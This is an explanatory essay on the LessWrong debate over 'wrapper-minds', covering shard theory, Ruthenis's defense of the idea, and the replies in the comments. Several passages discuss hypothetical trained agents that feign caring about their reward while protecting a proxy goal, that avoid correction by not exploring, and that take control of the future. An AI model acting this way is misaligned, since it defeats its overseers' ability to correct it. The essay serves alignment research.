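# Thane Ruthenis's "In Defense of Wrapper-Minds" and the Shard Theorists' Replies

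## What a wrapper-mind is, and why critics doubt that training would produce one

A wrapper-mind is a hypothetical artificial agent whose abilities all serve a single goal that nothing the agent learns or thinks can change. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) coined the name in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the second of two posts they published that June on LessWrong, a forum where much of the informal debate about AI risk takes place. Nostalgebraist thought writers there took this design for granted whenever they imagined artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, without giving a good reason for it. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two researchers then working out an account of motivation called shard theory, held much the same view. Late that year, another LessWrong writer, Thane Ruthenis, answered them in "In Defense of Wrapper-Minds",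 which argues that training does push capable agents toward the design, and that aligning one (getting its goal to match what people want) would be very difficult.

The dispute is about what training does to a neural network, which is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network produces an output, a formula scores it, and a procedure called gradient descent nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. This cycle repeats many times. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment, and the score is a reward that goes up when, for example, the network reaches the end of a maze. Engineers choose the reward function, but nobody specifies the goal, if any, that the trained network ends up with.

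### The wrapper and the skills inside it

In the first post nostalgebraist asked why anyone should assume that an AGI will optimize for a fixed goal, and spelled the assumption out. The AGI has one terminal goal, something it pursues for its own sake. The goal is a fixed part of its structure, so the agent's own thinking, left to itself, will never revise it. The outermost loop of the agent is a process of optimization aimed at this goal, and that loop, the wrapper, decides which of the agent's skills to use and when. Control runs one way only. The wrapper directs the skills, and nothing that happens among the skills can reach back and alter the goal. (An agent that merely behaves as though all this were true also counts.)

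Suppose an AGI has the terminal goal of making paperclips and also plays excellent chess. It wins because, while it plays, it runs a routine that optimizes for winning. "Maximize paperclips" contains no information about how to win at chess. Much broader skills, such as planning, proving theorems or working out what another person is thinking, are also abilities to optimize for some subgoal, and each would work just as well under a different terminal goal. Since the wrapper is an extra part around these skills and doesn't make the agent good at any of them, one may reasonably ask why it has to be there.

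The most important part of the definition is that a wrapper-mind's goal is fixed, however intricate it may be. LessWrong writers had argued at length over whether an advanced agent's preferences would be consistent with one another, and nostalgebraist left that question open.

The critics' main example is humans. People who expect an AGI to gain abilities quickly often point to how far humans outstripped the other apes, yet humans do not have the wrapper structure. Our goals change over the years, and we often welcome the change, which a wrapper would try to prevent. There is also no sign that we pulled ahead of chimpanzees by being more wrapper-like. We seem to have a set of general tools that serve many different goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential writer on AI risk in this community, had described one of those tools as the ability to trace consequences across domains: a chess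 move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the prize money rents a car, and the car goes to the supermarket for milk. nostalgebraist accepts that humans can do this and that an AGI would too. But a person can reason this way without having an outermost loop that always applies such reasoning to the whole world for a single purpose.

According to a familiar argument, an agent with a fixed goal will protect it, because a future self with a different goal would do less to achieve the current goal. This is true, nostalgebraist says, but beside the point, because the argument assumes the agent already has a wrapper. It explains how the wrapper would persist, but not how natural selection or gradient descent would have built it.

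One reply on the forum tried to close this gap with a story about a werewolf. Alice turns into a wolf at every full moon, and the wolf wants very different things. Once Alice is capable enough, she will chain the wolf up or cure herself, or the two will strike a bargain and become a single agent with a compromise goal. Shifting goals waste effort, so a capable agent has a motive to stop them shifting. The story works because Alice's two selves want incompatible things, but someone who gives up chess for gardening has no such conflict with their past self. Even where the motive exists, it bears on what an agent would do to itself once it could, which is a separate question from what training produces.

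### Shard theory and the role of reward

Turner and Pope's alternative to the wrapper is the mechanism described by shard theory, which they set out in September 2022. It is first a theory about people. When the brain's reward system fires, it strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward, so that they are more likely to recur in similar situations. Over many such events, this process forms shards, which are learned influences on decisions that are each active only in certain contexts.

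Turner (2022) gives an everyday example in *Reward is not the optimization target*. You go out for pizza with friends after work, thinking that it will be fun to see them, that the pizza shop is nearby, and later that there is a slice in front of you and you are hungry. You take a bite, the taste releases reward, and your brain assigns credit to the thoughts that got you there. Those thoughts will come more easily the next time you are hungry, near the shop and with friends, but mostly won't come up at your desk the next morning. When several shards are active at once, they favor different plans. Turner and Pope describe the result as a kind of bidding, though they do not think of shards as little people. They estimate that most shards are optimizers only to the degree that a thermostat is.

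Turner considers it crucial that none of the thoughts in the pizza story was about reward. Textbooks on reinforcement learning commonly describe the agent as trying to maximize reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts a closely related idea among the field's dogmas. This is the "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal an agent might have can be understood as maximizing some reward. Turner objects to inferring from such ideas that a trained agent will *want* reward. His essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. You could become one. If you had been thinking "this is going to set off my reward circuitry", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought. But this is one of several possible paths, and the most direct way onto it is to be motivated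 by reward already.

Turner gives two replies to the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so in the end it must select for agents that seek it. First, evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that care about genetic fitness, so the inference doesn't hold in general. Second, selecting for reward equally selects for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favors reaching the goal and reaching red things just as strongly as it favors getting reward. An agent that has come to care about putting away trash would even have a reason to leave its own reward button alone, since pressing it would turn the agent into one that no longer puts away trash.

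In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "policy gradient" methods without a model of the environment, in which reward simply makes the actions that earned it more likely. Other methods are closer to the textbook picture of an agent that pursues reward. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table of how much reward can be obtained from each state and uses it to choose actions. The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and the disagreement prompted a LessWrong thread titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner has also withdrawn one of the original 2022 arguments, that an agent early in training would know nothing about reward and so would have no reward-seeking thoughts to strengthen. A language model has read about reward in its training text long before reinforcement learning begins. In *2025-Era "Reward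 Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner concedes this and rates reward-seeking as more likely than before, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

Even if the argument about reward is right, it rules out only one candidate for a wrapper-mind's fixed goal. An agent devoted to collecting trash everywhere and always, and unable to reconsider, would not be a reward optimizer but would still be a wrapper-mind. The case against such an agent rests on the other half of shard theory, the claim that learned motives stay tied to contexts and compete with one another. In 2022 the evidence for this claim came mostly from humans, which Pope considered good evidence about machines. In a June 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Pope argued that brains and language models learn in strikingly similar ways, with a great deal of prediction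 and a little reinforcement learning to steer it. Pope added that GPT-4 was trained to minimize its prediction errors but does not have minimizing them as a goal. If brains and networks do learn alike, humans are closer to an actual example of what such training produces than to an analogy for it.

Good behavior in training will not settle whether training produces a wrapper-mind. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) compare three predictions: that powerful AIs will pursue reward, that they will have a mix of context-dependent patterns, and that they will have some nearly arbitrary long-term goal. They point out that all three rest on the same justification, that an AI with the predicted motivation would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favors.

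### Why nostalgebraist calls them the enemy

In the second post, nostalgebraist makes the separate claim that wrapper-minds would be terrible. One reason is that a powerful optimizer with nothing to check it pushes the world toward whatever state best satisfies its exact goal, and states that extreme tend to look awful by the standards of any other goal, even quite a similar one. Sharing most of your preferences is therefore not enough, nostalgebraist argues, because the agent will sacrifice the rest. Donald Hobson disputed this in the comments, writing that if you care about three things and the other mind cares about only two of them, the result is probably still pretty good for you. That depends on whether the third thing competes with the other two for resources. Hobson is right if the third is a by-product of the other two, but if it needs land or energy that could go to them instead,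 an unchecked optimizer will not leave any for it.

The other reason is that a wrapper-mind cannot revise its goal by reflecting on it. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of disordered magnets at thirty. Each love grows out of the one before as the person learns more about the world, though nobody planned the sequence and the eight-year-old could not have understood where it led. A wrapper-mind also learns more about the world, but its goal stays in its original terms. In time it may well recognize that the goal is naive and confused, and it will still pursue it, with what nostalgebraist describes as the powers of a thirty-million-year-old in the service of an eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. People have stubborn drives too, but they can notice a drive, question it and make plans to thwart it.

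The post's writer calls it "more poetic than argumentative", and its case that wrapper-minds are avoidable is short. Humans are not wrapper-minds, and neither, as far as anyone could tell in 2022, were most machine-learning models. The exceptions were programs like AlphaGo, whose makers deliberately put a search procedure around its network, and the network played Go fairly well without it. These examples show that considerable intelligence can exist without a wrapper, but they don't show whether further training would add one.

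Several commenters doubted that a changeable goal is any safer. Hobson imagined a paperclip maximizer that switches to staples if it sees a walrus wearing a hat. Its goal can change, but nobody would want to live with it. Only a tiny share of agents that aren't wrapper-minds revise their values in response to the kind of moral argument that persuades humans, and nostalgebraist's hope for an AGI that people could reason with depends on getting one of those. Charlie Steiner made a similar complaint about machines that are merely uncertain of their goals. This seems to be a gap in the argument. Shard theory offers one way to fill it, if human-like training tends to produce human-like revision, but that claim needs its own argument.

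Turner was delighted with the post, agreeing that wrapper-minds are an enemy and calling them "extremely unlikely to come into existence". Pope, in the same thread, thought them hard to build. A commenter called lc replied with a few lines of code for a loop that queries an oracle for the action that will yield the most paperclips, carries it out, and repeats. Pope granted that this would work given an oracle that can already pursue any goal you name, but he thought such an oracle would be hard to get. He expected that training a system to be competent at many goals would produce a system that *has* many goals, which you could not easily replace with one. He also expected that training it on a single goal in a complicated environment would produce a range of shallow stand-ins for that goal. Pope offered this as intuition, with human evolution as the precedent.

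### What human values are like, and what agents might build

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thinks nostalgebraist conflated two questions. The first is whether human values resemble a wrapper-mind's goal. Nesov agrees that they do not, and would expect the same of sufficiently human-like AGIs. The second is whether humans or AGIs will eventually build wrapper-minds to manage the future. Nesov thinks they should, because wrapper-minds are the most efficient way to achieve goals, and never building one would waste most of what the universe's resources could do. In his view, the danger probably begins with AGIs that are not wrapper-minds. These AGIs take control, then build wrapper-minds or become them, and the resulting goals exclude ours. This could happen even though human values are loose and changeable.

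A commenter called interstice suggested a way to accept part of this. A mature civilization might look from outside as though it were maximizing one goal, but consist of many human-like minds that had made a bargain. Building the wrapper-mind directly would be riskier, because a small error in its goal could ruin everything, whereas a bargain among many minds might survive small errors in how those minds started out.

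Turner was less accommodating about two standard reasons that Nesov had cited without necessarily endorsing them: that consistent decision-making implies a wrapper-mind, and that "optimization pressure" tends to create one. Turner asked why consistency would imply a wrapper-mind, and whether the pressure was supposed to be gradient descent acting on the network or the network acting on itself. Turner added that nobody had ever observed a trained network with a single internal optimizer whose goal was active in every context. In the post, Ruthenis tries to explain where the pressure comes from.

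## Ruthenis's case: why wrapper-minds are likely, and whether they can be aligned

Ruthenis published "In Defense of Wrapper-Minds" on 28 December 2022, six months after nostalgebraist's two posts. It opens with concessions. Ruthenis thinks the critics' arguments have merit and that shard theory describes a real stage in how agents come to have values, and does not believe that every intelligent thing must be a wrapper-mind. But every process known to produce intelligent things, including natural selection, improves an agent by small local steps, each of which has to raise some score right away. Ruthenis calls such processes greedy, and argues that they will push an agent toward the wrapper design if the agent's world is varied enough.

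Let R stand for the rule that produces the score. In reinforcement learning, R is the reward function. Corrections tend to shrink as training goes on, because an agent that does well by R needs less correcting. Ruthenis makes two claims about any "sufficiently strong" agent this process produces: it will contain an explicit representation of R and pursue R, and it will pursue nothing else.

### Why R, and why only R

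Ruthenis admits that the first claim is false in simple settings. A calculator "doesn't need to be a psychotic universe-eater to do its job". Reasoning about consequences is slow, and a quick habit that suits the environment often works just as well. Even in fairly complex environments, a set of shards can earn a high score because their combined aims form a good proxy for R, a goal that matches R in training but can differ from it elsewhere.

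Proxy goals start to fail when the training environments vary a lot. In Turner's example, where the goal is the only red object around, an agent does perfectly well by caring about red things. But if the agent is also trained in a thousand other buildings, some with red fire extinguishers and some with a blue goal, caring about red fails in many of them, and training corrects it. A better proxy would last longer, but Ruthenis thinks that with enough variety every proxy diverges from R somewhere. More shards don't help, because a set of shards has a proxy goal too. The only way to keep an agent pointed at R everywhere is to point it at R explicitly, which Ruthenis calls "almost tautologically true". Ruthenis later restated this claim in terms of machinery that generates new heuristics on the fly. The argument depends on there being enough variety, and no actual training run contains every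 possible environment, so in practice some proxies will survive.

The second claim relies on scarcity. An agent could pursue R and also like other things. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for each parcel it delivers and has come to like watching birds. When its battery is full, stopping by the pond doesn't affect its deliveries. When the battery is nearly flat, stopping makes it fail to deliver, and training weakens whatever made it stop. Ruthenis expects training to weaken every goal other than R in this way, in proportion to how distracting the goal is. A robot that passes up a chance to charge will also run short sooner or later, so training instills a drive to take every such chance. This argument borrows from the AI-safety idea of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals will want the same means, such as resources.

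The robot might instead learn to skip the pond only when its battery is low, and it would still like birds. Ruthenis's argument works only if hardship arrives without warning, so that the only safe policy is to treat every moment as if it might matter. This is true in some environments, but in others the robot can tell whether it is at risk by checking its battery gauge.

Ruthenis argues that the pressure Turner had asked about comes from gradient descent. Training stops changing an agent once the agent does whatever training would have pushed it to do. Ruthenis concludes that training is in effect a search for minds that have absorbed the rule used to correct them, and adds that greedy optimization processes are themselves a kind of goal-obsessed wrapper.

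Ruthenis then qualifies the argument considerably, granting that shards are "a real developmental milestone" and that inner misalignment, a mismatch between the goal an agent acquires and the one it was trained on, remains a serious problem. In Ruthenis's account, the movement toward a wrapper-mind will depend on the order of events, and it may end somewhere surprising or stop halfway, as it did with humans. It won't produce clean wrapper-minds. The remaining claim is that gradient descent moves agents toward R-optimizing wrapper-minds, however far they get. This is much weaker than the post's earlier statement that training would "necessarily" find an agent that pursues R.

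### From many heuristics to one goal

In the post, Ruthenis says little about how an agent would get from a set of shards to a single goal. *Value Formation*, a much longer essay Ruthenis published earlier in 2022, describes the mechanism. It starts with an agent that has a world-model and a collection of heuristics, each a function from some part of the world-model to a recommended action. Ruthenis supposes that the heuristics together already secure, say, half of the possible reward, but that the environment is too complex for fixed habits to do much better. So training builds general-purpose search, which has no goal of its own. Given a world-model and a desired state for some part of the world, it returns the actions that would bring the world as close to that state as possible.

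Ruthenis explains why training won't give the agent's search R as its goal, even though R looks like the obvious choice. The agent's world-model may not contain R at all, just as Stone Age humans had no concept of genes. Even if it does, connecting the search to R could take many updates, and the search would contribute nothing until the connection was complete. The change would also remove the heuristics from the agent's decisions, and they hold knowledge that the agent has nowhere else. For example, a habit of freezing at a rustle in the grass reflects facts about predators that the animal may not know. Because training is greedy, it won't make a change that worsens the agent's performance now, even if that change would lead to a better agent later.

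At first, the heuristics control the search. Ruthenis sees the same arrangement in humans: pain forces us to think only about how to end it, fear keeps us from considering certain plans, and a sudden threat makes us jump back whatever we had intended. Meanwhile, the search learns to work out what the heuristics are for, partly by simulating situations and checking which heuristics activate.

Ruthenis gives an example in a comment under the essay. You are resting in an unfamiliar forest at night when you hear crunching sounds, and you are suddenly on guard without knowing why. On reflection, you realize that this alertness protects you from ambush. Once "avoid ambushes" is an explicit goal, you can plan for it in ways the reflex never could, such as camping away from a noisy waterfall or watching for movement in the tall grass. Together with "escape from fights you can't win", this goal then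 suggests a more general one, "avoid death".

Ruthenis calls this repeated merging "value compilation." When two goals turn out to serve a third, the agent adopts the third and stops caring about the other two for their own sake. For example, a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows decides that he really values status, and would then happily swap them for yachts and champagne. If two goals are unrelated, like a taste in fruit and a view on the Oxford comma, the agent keeps both. If they conflict, it weighs them by how strongly the underlying heuristics fire, or breaks one into the wants behind it and looks for another way to satisfy those. A smoker who worries about his health, and who smokes mainly to relax and feel cool, might carry a fidget toy instead.

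An agent has several reasons to make this effort. If its heuristics take turns controlling its behavior, it will keep working against its own past and future plans. Running through a long list of rules is also slow, which is dangerous when the agent has to react quickly, such as when someone attacks it with a club. Abstract goals also apply in more environments. A person who cares about satisfying preferences can make moral judgments even in an alien civilization, where someone who knows only the customs of one small culture would have no basis for judging.

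The end point of this process is hard to predict. Someone who reads about spiders in a country with few of them may decide that they like spiders, then discover in a country full of them that they are terrified. They might then settle on liking spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear. If they had met plenty of spiders from the start, they might never have come to like them much. Some heuristics also interfere with the merging. Ruthenis explains deontologists, who hold to moral rules whatever the consequences, as people who stop the process partway and accept some inconsistency. In the limit of infinite training, training would write the final goal into the network's weights. But Ruthenis expects the agent to become superintelligent long before that, and to choose for itself which goal ends up there.

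This is hard to reconcile with the post, where Ruthenis argues that training finds an agent that pursues R. In the essay, no gradient leads from an idle search to one aimed at R, and the final goal is only a proxy. Ruthenis also explains there why training never closes the gap. Once the agent's goal agrees with R in 95% of cases, making the agent better at pursuing its existing goal usually improves performance more than correcting that goal would. Later, a sufficiently capable agent understands that training could change its goal, and it protects the goal by acting as though it cared about R. Any further gain in ability then also makes it better at pretending.

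The post and the essay can be reconciled if the post describes what training would favor and the essay describes what training can reach. Ruthenis says roughly this in the comments on the essay. A wrapper-mind that maximizes R would be a great design by the standard gradient descent optimizes for, but gradient descent has no direct route to it and relies on "weird hacks", which in effect leave the agent to figure out what it was optimized for and then do that. On this reading, the post's first claim is wrong about the agents that training produces, which would be wrapper-minds with some goal close to R.

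The source of the pressure also changes in the fuller account. Ruthenis says explicitly that the merging happens while the agent runs, without gradient descent, so the network largely acts on itself. This makes the argument closer to the story of Alice and the werewolf than the post would suggest. It also makes the argument depend on examples of merging that nearly all come from human life, and Ruthenis grants that most humans never finish the process.

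### Aiming a wrapper-mind

Ruthenis writes in the post that aligning a wrapper-mind to a given goal is "a very difficult task", and that gradient descent will probably "fail horribly" at it. In another comment thread, Ruthenis calls wrapper-minds a bad tool for any given job, but only because they are "so effective they need to be aimed with impossible precision". Ruthenis accepts nostalgebraist's charge that a wrapper-mind with a slightly wrong goal would be terrible, but denies that this makes one any less likely, because gradient descent keeps strengthening whatever delivers results, even where people could see the danger and hold back.

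In a 2023 essay on what a utopia-maximizer would look like, Ruthenis considered whether any goal would be worth aiming at if we could aim precisely, and argued that a fixed goal need not mean a fixed world. Even a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to freeze its paperclips. They could drift around one another, and the particles inside them could move freely, without affecting the goal. Similarly, a utopia-maximizer could be equally satisfied with an enormous range of worlds. People could change, make new friends and reorganize their societies, while the machine guarded against nightmarish outcomes. Ruthenis thinks a wrapper-mind could itself be a person who grows and changes within the bounds of its goal.

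This is a fair reply to the worry that the world would be stuck forever in one arrangement. It is a much weaker reply to nostalgebraist's complaint about the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship, which was that the goal might rest on a confusion. A utopia-maximizer could not revise its goal even if the people living under it changed their minds about what makes a life good.

Ruthenis hopes to find the right goal by moving to a higher level of abstraction. A pizza lover who hates seafood and a seafood lover who hates pizza want incompatible worlds, but both want tasty food. Most people's preferences might similarly converge on something like human flourishing. A commenter objected that such agreement achieves very little, because what matters is how the abstract words map onto actual choices. If we describe every world as either "good" or "bad", everyone will agree to make the world good,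 but they may disagree completely about which worlds are good.

Ruthenis answered with a toy model of six possible worlds, *a* to *f*. One agent likes *a* best, the other likes *c* best, *b* is the obvious compromise, and both dislike *d*, *e* and *f*. Both agents therefore prefer the first three worlds, grouped as *x*, to the last three, grouped as *y*. The commenter then supposed that the other agent is a flatworm, *b* is the present world, and *c* is a flatworm's paradise, and argued that a person would not be "happy enough" with just any world in *x* and would keep trying to move from *b* to *a*. Ruthenis replied that the person would still be far happier than in *d*, *e* or *f*, and that a finer compromise might leave the flatworm its own cubic mile of ground.

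The commenter's argument seems stronger. Agreement on *x* over *y* is enough for a safety net, but a machine that controls the future also has to choose a particular world within *x*, and the people it serves disagree about which one. Ruthenis also worries that people have preferences about how their values should be combined. Simulating someone's mind may be the only way to work out what they would finally endorse, and the answer could still depend on what the simulated person saw first.

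### Whether an explicit goal would be easier to edit

If an AI has a single explicit goal, an engineer might be able to find and replace it. Ruthenis comes closest to this idea in *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (2022), where the "sharp left turn" is the point in training when an AI's abilities suddenly take off. Ruthenis argues that if developers can give the AI a safe enough goal before then, the goal should last because the AI will protect it. Developers might only need tools that reveal the AI's goal, not the rest of its thinking. But Ruthenis immediately adds that the goal may be too vague or too spread out for such tools to work. It also doesn't help that the goal lasts if developers have given the AI the wrong one.

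That essay used humanity as its precedent, since human values supposedly survived the rise of civilization. Commenters pointed out that people five hundred years ago burned cats for entertainment and would have managed the galaxy badly by our standards. Ruthenis conceded that shard theory had weakened the claim. Even two people alive today might end up with different final values.

*Value Formation* contains a plan for editing an AI's goal. Ruthenis had lost faith in the approach that shard theory suggests, which is to give an AI one strong shard that cares about humans and trust that it will keep its influence as the AI's values merge. The AI might decide that it likes humanity only as an instance of something more abstract, and trade us away as the vain man trades his car for a yacht. So Ruthenis proposes to train an AI until general-purpose search appears, wipe out all its heuristics,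 and connect the search directly to a concept of human values or, more likely, of corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction from people. The result would be an "aligned/corrigible wrapper-mind". Losing the heuristics makes the AI less capable for a while, which engineers could accept but a greedy process never would. Engineers would have to act as soon as the search appeared, since an AI that had already merged its values could resist. They would also have to work out how a search without heuristics could set itself new tasks, and Ruthenis had not yet looked into how hard that would be.

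The plan resembles one by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes finding the search process inside a trained AI and the AI's own concept of what we want, then pointing the search at that concept. This would eliminate inner misalignment, because people would set the goal directly. The method assumes that the AI contains a search process that can take on any target and that its concepts are close enough to ours. It leaves open which target to choose, and Wentworth would not trust it with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target means "game over".

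Commenters mostly objected to the first assumption. The chess program Stockfish does search, but its strength comes from shortcuts that apply only to winning. If its goal were changed to maximizing the number of pawns it ever has, its tables of solved endgames would become useless. If a capable AI also relies mostly on such shortcuts, giving it a new target will make it much weaker. Another commenter asked why gradient descent would not already have hardwired reward as the target, if hardwiring a target did no harm. Wentworth answered that the AI would keep setting its own subgoals, and that only the outermost target would change. Ruthenis's account offers a different answer, that gradient descent can't make a change that temporarily worsens performance. Wentworth thought the method would work even on an adult human, but that the result would pursue its one target single-mindedly, as a wrapper-mind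 does, and be quite unlike a normal person.

Neither plan depends on the AI's existing goal being easy to read, and Ruthenis did not expect it to be. In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* (2022), Ruthenis argues that parts of a network which exchange information need a consistent format for it, and that someone who worked out the format could read everything written in it. Shards have to exchange signals, but they can work differently inside, so each would have to be deciphered separately. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, from January 2023, extends this to the goals an AI acquires in training, whose internals Ruthenis expects to be "totally incomprehensible and ad-hoc". The world-model should be the easiest part to read, because every other part of the AI has to draw on it. Reading it might make Wentworth's plan easier by revealing the *target*,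 the concept that people want the AI to pursue. This gives some reason to hope that engineers could write in a new goal, although it does not make the existing goal easier to find.

Even the hope about world-models had some evidence against it. Researchers had edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then talked about the tower as though it stood there, but didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome. If the model had kept everything it knew about Rome in one place, it should have mentioned the tower. Ruthenis suspected that this was partly because the tools were poor and partly because the models of the time were not yet capable enough to need a unified world-model.

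By September 2025 Ruthenis had given up on aligning agents directly. Ruthenis writes in *Research Agenda* that there was too much research left to do and too little time, and that the main difficulty to avoid was the instability of value reflection, the process by which an agent works out what it really values. Ruthenis now aimed to build a world-model that people could read, with no agent attached, and to search it for the knowledge needed to solve alignment or make humans more intelligent.

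## The shard theorists' replies and Ruthenis's answers

The comments under *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* are many times longer than the post, and most of them belong to a single exchange between Ruthenis and a critic who argues largely from shard theory. The critic first objected that Ruthenis had conflated two questions. One is how a trained agent makes decisions. It could be a wrapper-mind, a bundle of reflexes or a hierarchy of smaller agents. The other is what the agent wants, which could be R or something that only correlated with R in training. The critic argued that a clever wrapper-mind with some other goal would score as well in training as an agent that pursued R, so training could not select for one over the other.

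Ruthenis replied that such an agent would work out what R is and decide to act as an R-pursuer, "essentially becoming" one. It might stop acting that way in an unfamiliar situation, but more varied training leaves fewer of those. The critic would reject the word "essentially", because an agent that only pretends to want R will stop pursuing it as soon as pretending no longer helps it get what it wants. Developers also cannot train it in every possible situation. There are far too many, and developers would have to foresee the situations that the AI itself might bring about, so they would be trying to outthink the AI.

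The critic is right about this, and Ruthenis's own *Value Formation* describes such a pretender. But a pretender can still be a wrapper-mind, so the objection weakens the claim that the goal will be R but not the claim about the design. The critic also complained that Ruthenis had barely argued for the design. Ruthenis thought that an agent could stay pointed at R in enough different situations only if its outermost loop pointed at R, so that a claim about behavior was already a claim about structure. The critic replied that many internal designs produce the same behavior in training, and that choosing among them takes further argument, for instance about which designs gradient descent finds most easily.

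The critic also suspected that the argument was a tautology. The critic found it easy to imagine a training run that selects for R throughout and still yields a capable agent that wants something else. If Ruthenis can always answer that the training wasn't varied enough or didn't select hard enough, then the argument amounts to the claim that selecting hard enough to get an R-pursuer will get you one. Ruthenis began by answering "Well, yes", then argued that each new training scenario carries information about what R is, and that training puts this information into the agent. With complete variety and no remaining error, only R would fit, and Ruthenis held that real training approximates this ideal.

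But the information might enter the agent's model of the world without affecting its goals. A tax evader may know the tax code better than an honest taxpayer. The critic described an agent that knows the exact code of R and uses that knowledge to avoid further correction. And even if complete variety would work, it might take a trillion episodes, and the agent could have settled on a proxy goal during the first million and learned to protect it. Ruthenis granted that the ideal might have been the wrong way to frame the argument, and offered another framing.

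### Three agents in a maze

An invented example helps explain the objections about fixed points, which are states that further training on the same situations would not change. Suppose an agent trains in 100 mazes and earns one point whenever it reaches the cheese. The cheese is in the top right corner in 95 of the mazes and elsewhere in the other five. One possible agent heads for the corner, another looks for cheese, and a third has memorized a separate route to the cheese for each maze.

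| Agent | Training reward | Remaining pressure to change | In a new maze with the cheese in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-seeker | 95 of 100 | Some, from the five mazes it fails | Goes to the corner |
| Cheese-seeker | 100 of 100 | None | Finds the cheese |
| Memorizer | 100 of 100 | None | Has no rule that applies |

One commenter in effect defended the memorizer, asking why it should matter that a set of shards would diverge from R somewhere if they handle every case that comes up in training. Such shards are already at a fixed point. An R-pursuer may be at one too, but that doesn't show that any gradient leads there. Similarly, a population of animals born as wrapper-minds might be genetically stable, although nothing in evolution was pushing an ordinary population toward that state.

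Ruthenis thought this was the core of the disagreement and answered with a dilemma. Either the shards act exactly as an R-optimizer would, or they earn less reward. If they earn less, and a series of small improvements leads from them to an R-optimizer, gradient descent will make those improvements. The memorizer fits neither case, because it earns exactly as much as the cheese-seeker in training but behaves differently everywhere else. Gradient descent uses only the training scores, so it can't separate the two. A built-in preference for simpler networks could break the tie, but it would not necessarily help Ruthenis's argument. Another comment pointed out that an agent might save space by leaving out R and generating goals like "win this game of Go" as they came up.

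The corner-seeker looks more promising for Ruthenis, since it fails in five mazes. But an agent in reinforcement learning gets feedback only on what it actually does. If it goes to the corner every time and never finds the cheese, no reward will strengthen a better route. Ruthenis's main critic had made this point in general terms, arguing that an agent that stops exploring, avoids rewards or breaks out of training will also escape correction, whatever it wants. A further comment gave the example of an R that gives high reward for taking drugs. An agent that always refuses drugs never collects that reward, so training never pushes it toward them. The only training this commenter could imagine reliably producing an R-maximizer would guarantee that the agent repeatedly tried every rewarding course of action, which is a much stronger condition than variety. Nobody had yet made an image classifier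 that withstands every small, malicious change to a picture, and there are far more possible histories of the world than pictures.

The critic's examples show that this takes little cunning. Suppose engineers retrain a strong chess program, rewarding it only for sending its king out unprotected in front of the enemy pawns. The program has learned to guard its king, so it never makes the move and never gets the reward. In another example, a chatbot that learns from user ratings starts out worse at Chinese than at English. Because it gets better ratings in English, it learns to steer conversations toward English and gets less and less practice in Chinese.

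Ruthenis had argued that training would have plenty of time to work because an AI won't be able to resist it until late in its development, just as humans spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers still subject to natural selection. This is a reasonable argument about deliberate resistance, but it doesn't address an agent that had bad luck on the left-hand path early on and has turned right ever since. Ruthenis admitted to sometimes forgetting about exploration, and suggested that any training able to produce AGI would need a very curious agent, able to discover strategies as odd as inventing technology. Curiosity would make gaps in exploration rarer, but it would have to be unlimited to eliminate them.

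### Too many mazes to memorize

In Ruthenis's restated argument, the environment is so complex that the agent cannot store a heuristic for every situation it will meet. Suppose there are a million mazes and the agent has room for 100 rules. The memorizer now fails almost everywhere, and a successful agent has to work out its route on the spot. Ruthenis calls the machinery that does this a heuristic generator, and more or less equates it with general intelligence. An environment is "sufficiently diverse" if an agent trained in it has to develop one. Training would push the generator's output toward serving R, and the generator would have to rank above the shards so that it could suppress or rewrite them when circumstances changed.

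This argument is better because we can check whether an environment is diverse enough without first asking whether the agent pursues R. The critic agreed that a capable agent would have such machinery. But limited memory explains only why the agent has a planner. If the cheese is still in the corner in 95% of the million mazes, an agent that plans excellent routes to the corner will collect 950,000 points. Whether training changes its goal from the corner to the cheese still depends on how often going to the corner fails and whether the agent ever discovers something better.

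Ruthenis also became less definite about the generator's design. It might be a fixed wrapper or "some emergent property of a shard economy", and would probably be more convoluted than either. This let the critic ask why the shards couldn't simply use the generator as a tool. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent could use it to produce suitable heuristics, store them with the others and continue as usual. In the mazes, one shard might steer the agent toward the smell of cheese, another toward the corner when there is no smell, and a third through the remaining passages if the corner is empty. All three could use the same planner to reach their destinations. Such an agent would find the cheese every time without any single goal controlling its behavior.

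A planner that accepts any goal even has some advantage. If the way to win a race is to build a fast boat, the agent has to think about boats for a while, and constant reminders about winning would distract it.

Ruthenis objected that shards would give the planner nothing to aim for in a truly unfamiliar place, whereas a goal that holds everywhere would. The critic thought some shard would still respond to something there, perhaps by prompting the planner to look for ways to find out what actions are available. The critic added that wanting to "win" would help little, because a game that looks like a shooter might reward standing still for thirty seconds, and any agent would have to discover that by trying things.

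Ruthenis argued that an agent trained on thousands of games can win one it has never seen by exploring it, building a model of it and deriving a goal closely tied to winning. Since the agent does this reliably in new games, Ruthenis reasoned, the part that derives the goal must contain some general idea of winning. The critic thought this part looked exactly like a bunch of shards, since it could recognize cues from earlier games, such as two teams in different colors, and suggest what had worked before. Ruthenis saw no meaningful difference between a general idea of winning and a stock of such cues.

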